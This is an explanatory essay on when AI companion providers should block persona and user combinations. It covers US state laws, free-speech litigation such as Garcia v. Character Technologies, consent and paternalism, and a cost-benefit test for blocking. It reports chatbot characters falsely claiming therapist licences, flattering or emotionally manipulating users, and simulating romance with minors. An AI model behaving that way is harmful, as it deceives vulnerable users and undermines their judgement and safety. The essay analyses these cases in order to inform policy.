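Common Sense Media, a non-profit that advises parents on media, wants companies to remove dangerous features before a child encounters them. It worked with State Senator Kristen Gonzalez and the attorney general's office on the bill that became New York's Article 48, according to the New York State Senate. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* quotes the non-profit's complaint that tech companies use children as "guinea pigs". This is the best argument for blocking known dangerous combinations in advance, because a company that waits for proof of harm will get it only after its characters have hurt people.

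The Straits Times reports that Tech:NYC, which represents New York's tech industry, replied that the law's language is vague and that safety measures shouldn't cut children off from tools that help them learn. This is a good objection to the ban on authority figures but a weaker one to a ban on simulated romance with minors, because an AI can tutor children without simulating romance.

OpenAI mostly restricts what its models do and lets users choose how they do it. Under the approach described in OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), a model should generally roast a user who asks for it, although it avoids abuse by default, but should refuse to help a user make a bomb. OpenAI argues that if its models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But OpenAI acknowledges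 that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec and rarely know a user's full situation. It also has extra safeguards for users under 18, so it doesn't treat everyone the same.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would restrict AI companions by age. Tulfo and Liu (2026) report in *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* that the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously advanced the senators' GUARD Act in April 2026, and that the bill was awaiting a full Senate vote in June. Blumenthal told them that keeping the chatbots away from children and verifying ages was even more important than overseeing the models. An age limit is easier to apply than judging millions of characters, and children are less able than adults to consent to the risks. The drawback is that children lose access to kind companions as well as cruel ones.

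The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, argues in *California's new chatbot law has a free speech problem* that the public, not government officials, should decide how people use new communication tools. This argument is strong for adults. A woman who wants a cruel character usually knows her own reasons better than a company does, and nobody would stop her from reading about the same character in a novel. But FIRE objects to government control, so a provider could accept its argument and still refuse to host some characters.

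A provider can combine these approaches. For example, it could give adults a wide choice of personas, check the model's responses to all users, and block a few combinations for children. It is harder to decide which approach should prevail when they conflict.

### Does consent last?

Suppose an adult asks an AI companion to agree with everything she says. At first she can tell when it is flattering her. After six months she trusts it more than she trusts her sister, and when she says her sister is jealous of her, it agrees. Her original consent was valid, but the companion now influences any decision about whether to keep it. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media told Pluribus News that companions can emotionally manipulate users of any age.

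Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good, and philosophers distinguish two kinds. Soft paternalism protects someone whose choice is uninformed or not fully voluntary, while hard paternalism overrides an informed and fully voluntary choice. Many people who reject hard paternalism accept the soft kind. They could support a provider intervening in the example if the companion had weakened the woman's judgement, but not merely because her choice was unwise.

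Critics of intervention can answer that love, religion and demanding sports coaches also change how people think. If any change in judgement cancelled consent, a company could override every user whose views it disliked, so the standard has to be narrower. A persona undermines consent when it makes the user less able to reconsider, for instance by begging her not to leave or telling her that her friends are lying. A strict running coach doesn't do this. The provider also has a duty to the user that a stranger with the same opinion of her friendships wouldn't have, because it controls the persona's replies and may earn more the longer she stays.

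One remedy is to ask the user to renew her consent outside the character. The Future of Privacy Forum recommends that users opt in to personalisation and be able to withdraw, and a provider could apply the same rule to personas. Every few weeks, the default assistant could show the user the instructions she wrote and ask whether she still wants them, without the companion commenting on her answer.

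Users could also set limits in advance. Someone recovering from an eating disorder could tell the provider to switch off her blunt coach persona if she ever mentions skipping meals, and to wait a day before switching it back on at her request. The provider would then be enforcing her own decision. She could still open another app, so the limit would help most if her urge to talk to the coach passed quickly.

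Consent is weakest when the wish for the persona is part of a user's illness. A person with anorexia may ask for a brutally honest counsellor because she believes she deserves cruelty about food. A warning that the counsellor is harsh wouldn't protect her, since she wants the harshness. But most people who ask for a harsh coach aren't ill, so the provider needs some sign of illness before it treats the request as a symptom.

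### Who is responsible, and for whose safety?

A provider is more responsible for a character it hosts and promotes than for one that a user types privately. It can read a public character's description, check how many people use the character, and remove it. If it recommends the character on its home page, it has also helped bring in those users. When a user types a character into a private chat, the provider has no chance to review or remove it before the first message.

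A private character can hurt its user as badly as a public one, and may do worse, since the user can write it around her own weaknesses. The provider should therefore apply the same protections to every conversation. The difference in its responsibility for public and private characters should affect only what it does in advance. It can review popular public characters by hand. Reading everyone's private characters would also be much more intrusive.

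Responsibility can extend to the company that supplied the model. The judge in Megan Garcia's lawsuit let her argue that Google was liable as the maker of a component of Character.AI. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that such liability could lead model makers to stop other companies from customising their models.

FIRE's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* makes a similar argument using a case about a mushroom guide. Two foragers needed liver transplants after relying on the book, but a federal appeals court refused to hold its publisher liable because the threat of such lawsuits could deter people from sharing ideas. FIRE expects that AI developers facing broad liability would also restrict useful information. If providers were liable only for dangers they knew about or could have found through reasonable testing, they would have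 less reason to block every character that might lead to a lawsuit.

A user's consent matters less when someone else is at risk. An adult can accept risks to herself, but she can't accept them for someone she cheats with the help of an AI playing a fraudster. This strengthens the case for intervention, though not necessarily for blocking the persona.

Vandana Joshi is suing OpenAI after a gunman killed her husband and another person at Florida State University in April 2025. Her suit alleges that ChatGPT told the gunman about guns, the busy times at the student union and the kinds of shootings that attract attention, but failed to "connect the dots". Brown (2026) replies in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* that people ask each of these questions for innocent reasons, and that the gunman may have asked them in separate conversations. Joshi has told the court that the First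 Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

The allegations Brown describes don't depend on a persona, so blocking cruel characters would probably have made no difference. The dispute is about how much of a user's history a provider should consider together. For most harm to third parties, it is better to start with a rule on outputs. Impersonation is an exception, because the persona itself can harm the person it imitates.

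### Is a ban on a pairing less intrusive than a ban on a role?

Banning all therapist characters would remove gentle listeners and training simulations. Both would stay available if the ban covered only the combination of a therapist character that claims a licence and a user who wants real treatment, so this narrower ban restricts less of what people can do.

Blocking a role only for certain users can be more intrusive than banning it for everyone. A provider can enforce a full ban by reading the persona, but a ban that applies only to teenagers or people in crisis requires information about the user. FIRE argues that age checks will make it harder to have sensitive conversations anonymously, such as when a teenager describes her parents' fight or a young athlete tracks weight. Some adults might reasonably prefer losing a role altogether to having software look for signs of distress in everything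 they write.

A provider can avoid part of this trade-off. It can ban pairing cruelty with counselling without collecting any information about the user. If a rule depends on age, it can ask for proof of age only when someone opens a restricted character. Monitoring users for distress is the most intrusive option, and is easier to defend when the possible harm is severe.

### What US free-speech law allows

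The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits what the government can do about speech, whether through legislation or court-awarded damages. It doesn't stop a private company from setting rules for its own product. OpenAI can decide that ChatGPT won't play a jealous boyfriend, but a state that requires this may have to defend the requirement in court.

Courts have barely begun to decide how this applies to chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Character.AI, its founders and Google asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss Garcia's claims before trial. At that stage, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed.

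Conway held that Character.AI could assert its users' First Amendment right to receive the chatbots' "speech". But she was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage", according to an Associated Press report republished by the Free Speech Center. She allowed the product liability claims only where they concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks, rather than ideas expressed in it. Goldman reports that she also allowed a claim of deceptive business practices, which cited characters labelled as therapists, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

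The ruling didn't establish that chatbot output is never speech, that the app was defective, or that it caused Sewell Setzer's death. The case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the speech question, as Dobson Santiago (2026) notes in *The Listener's First Amendment*. Other courts are free to disagree with Conway.

Goldman argues that words strung together are obviously speech, whoever the speaker is. The digital rights group EFF (2025) argued in a court brief that a chatbot's output can reflect the expressive choices of its creators and users. It warned that without any protection, the government could ban chatbots that criticise the government. This argument seems especially strong for user-made characters, because a person often wrote the greeting and description.

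Dobson Santiago would rely on the user's right to receive ideas and information, but let the state regulate how a system operates. He admits that speech and operation are hard to separate in a companion. If a company designs one to hold a lonely teenager's attention with manipulative language, the defect is what the companion tells the teenager. A persona raises the same problem because it is meant to shape what the assistant tells the user. A state would therefore struggle to defend a ban on jealous characters as a rule about product design alone.

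A social media case shows that a court can still accept the distinction between design and content. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that in June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a young user, reasoning that the verdict rested on the platforms' design and not their content. Meta expects a higher court to overturn the ruling.

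No lawsuit against New York's or California's companion chatbot laws appears to have been reported by late November 2026. NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, sued New York that month over warning labels on social media, as reported in The Straits Times' *New York sued over law requiring social media 'warning label'*. It also challenged a New York law on the content that social media companies deliver to minors, according to Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *NetChoice Sues Over NY Teen Social Media Restriction Law*. Neither case is about chatbots, but earlier rulings on children's media suggest how a challenge to the chatbot laws might go:

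- In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. FIRE emphasises that the Court refused to treat games differently from books because they are interactive.
- In February 2026 a federal judge blocked a Virginia law limiting under-16s to an hour of social media a day. CNA's *Judge blocks Virginia law restricting social media for children* reports that she found it too broad, because adults would have to verify their ages, and also too narrow, because it exempted interactive games that might be just as addictive.
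- An Arkansas law forbade platforms to evoke addiction in minors, including through "online bots that appear human". A judge found this provision unconstitutionally vague, partly because a platform could be liable for an effect it had no reasonable way to foresee, according to Goldman (2026), in *Court Enjoins Another Arkansas Segregate-and-Suppress Law*.
- In June 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Ohio over its law restricting minors' use of social media, as Masnick and Gellis report in *Netchoice stories*. They also note that the Supreme Court has allowed age checks for pornography sites.

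California's law is easier to defend than New York's under the reasoning of the Arkansas ruling, because it requires only "reasonable measures" to prevent the listed behaviours. Limits on sexual role-play with minors are probably easier to defend than limits on flattery, because courts have long given states more power to restrict children's access to sexual material.

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has challenged a state law about harm to third parties, Minnesota's ban on apps and websites that create fake sexualised images of people. xAI argues that the law would make it liable even if the person depicted had consented or the image had artistic value, according to CBS News' *Elon Musk's xAI sues to stop Minnesota law banning nudification technology*. A federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case proceeds, according to MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification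 app law over xAI objection* (2026). Techdirt's *Judge* (2026), a critical account, attributes the decision to xAI waiting almost three months to sue, so it may have little bearing on whether the law is constitutional.

### A test for blocking

A provider that wants to block a combination should be able to answer five questions.

1. How severe is the harm, and did the person at risk agree to it?
2. How strong is the evidence that the combination causes it?
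3. Does the harm depend on the combination? If one part is dangerous alone, the provider should restrict that part. If the harm comes from the model's general behaviour, it should fix the model.
4. Would a milder measure prevent most of the harm?
5. What would legitimate users lose?

The first two answers affect each other, because a provider should act on weaker evidence when the harm is worse. Let *p* be the probability that a combination is dangerous, *H* the net benefit of blocking it if it is, and *C* the cost of blocking it if it isn't. Blocking is worthwhile on average if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means

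*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

If *H* and *C* are equal, the provider should be more than 50% sure that the combination is dangerous before blocking it. If *H* is 19 times as large as *C*, the threshold is 5%. People will disagree about the values of *H* and *C*. The provider needs evidence that *p* is above the threshold, not just an imagined case in which a character causes a death, and it should lift the block if later tests bring *p* below the threshold.

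*H* should include only the harm that a milder measure would leave. Suppose 40 of a character's 10,000 users would come to serious harm. Softening the character would prevent 30 of those cases, and blocking it would prevent only 34 because some users would move to a similar character elsewhere. The provider should therefore weigh the loss of the character for the other 9,960 users against the four additional cases that blocking would prevent, not all 34. Blocking might still be justified if those four cases were deaths.

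The table applies the five questions to three cases.

| | Licensed therapist, suicidal adult | Jealous partner, 15-year-old | Manipulative villain, adult's novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Possible death | Isolation and sexual pressure, possibly self-harm | Low for the writer |
| Evidence | Characters do claim licences; evidence on the therapist role is mixed | Simulations with adult users and allegations about teenagers; little on jealousy itself | Little sign of harm to writers |
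| Does the harm depend on the combination? | The false licence is harmful even without a crisis | Yes, mainly on romance and age | Only if the villain's target becomes a real person |
| Milder measure | Remove the licence and involve human help | Removing the jealousy leaves the romance | Check outputs and provide a way out of the scene |
| Cost of blocking | Low for the licence, high for the whole conversation | Moderate, if other fiction stays available | High |
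| Decision | Block the false claim and keep talking | Block | Allow |

The false licence should go whether or not the user is suicidal. Someone who believes she already has a therapist may put off finding a real one, and she can't give informed consent to a relationship based on a lie. An assistant can give the same advice without claiming a licence. She might follow that advice more readily if she believed it came from a professional, but she may stop trusting all of it if she discovers the lie during a crisis.

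Ending the conversation may leave a suicidal person with nobody to talk to that night, and losing a familiar companion can itself cause distress. The assistant should keep responding kindly, say that it is an AI, give the person a crisis contact and encourage them to reach someone nearby. It should drop any part of the persona that gets in the way. This is soft paternalism, because the crisis may be temporary and may keep the person from seeing all their options. A provider must still follow local law, and Illinois forbids it to offer therapy at all.

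The provider should block the romantic role for the 15-year-old even if the partner isn't jealous. A partner who objects when she sees her friends is worse than a sweet one, but both simulate intimacy with a child and give her a reason to rely on the app. A warning probably wouldn't deter her, and her consent carries less weight than an adult's.

An AI playing a jealous boyfriend can ask a teenager where she was last night and remember her answer, which a character in a novel can't do. That difference gives a provider a good reason to block the character for teenagers, although FIRE could point out that they read novels about jealous boyfriends and have First Amendment rights of their own. A state might not be able to rely on the same difference after the Supreme Court's ruling on video games. The provider can make the block less restrictive by letting the teenager write a story about a jealous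 couple in which neither character treats her as a partner. It can also check ages only for romantic characters, so that an adult who wants help with a spreadsheet doesn't have to prove their age.

When an assistant plays a manipulative villain for a novelist, the villain manipulates another character, and the novelist decides what happens next. If a provider worries that people will use fiction to disguise a request for a working scam or a poison, it can set rules on outputs without banning the villain. But if the novelist starts asking the villain whether to stop speaking to her own sister, the manipulation has a real target, and the assistant should step out of character before it answers.
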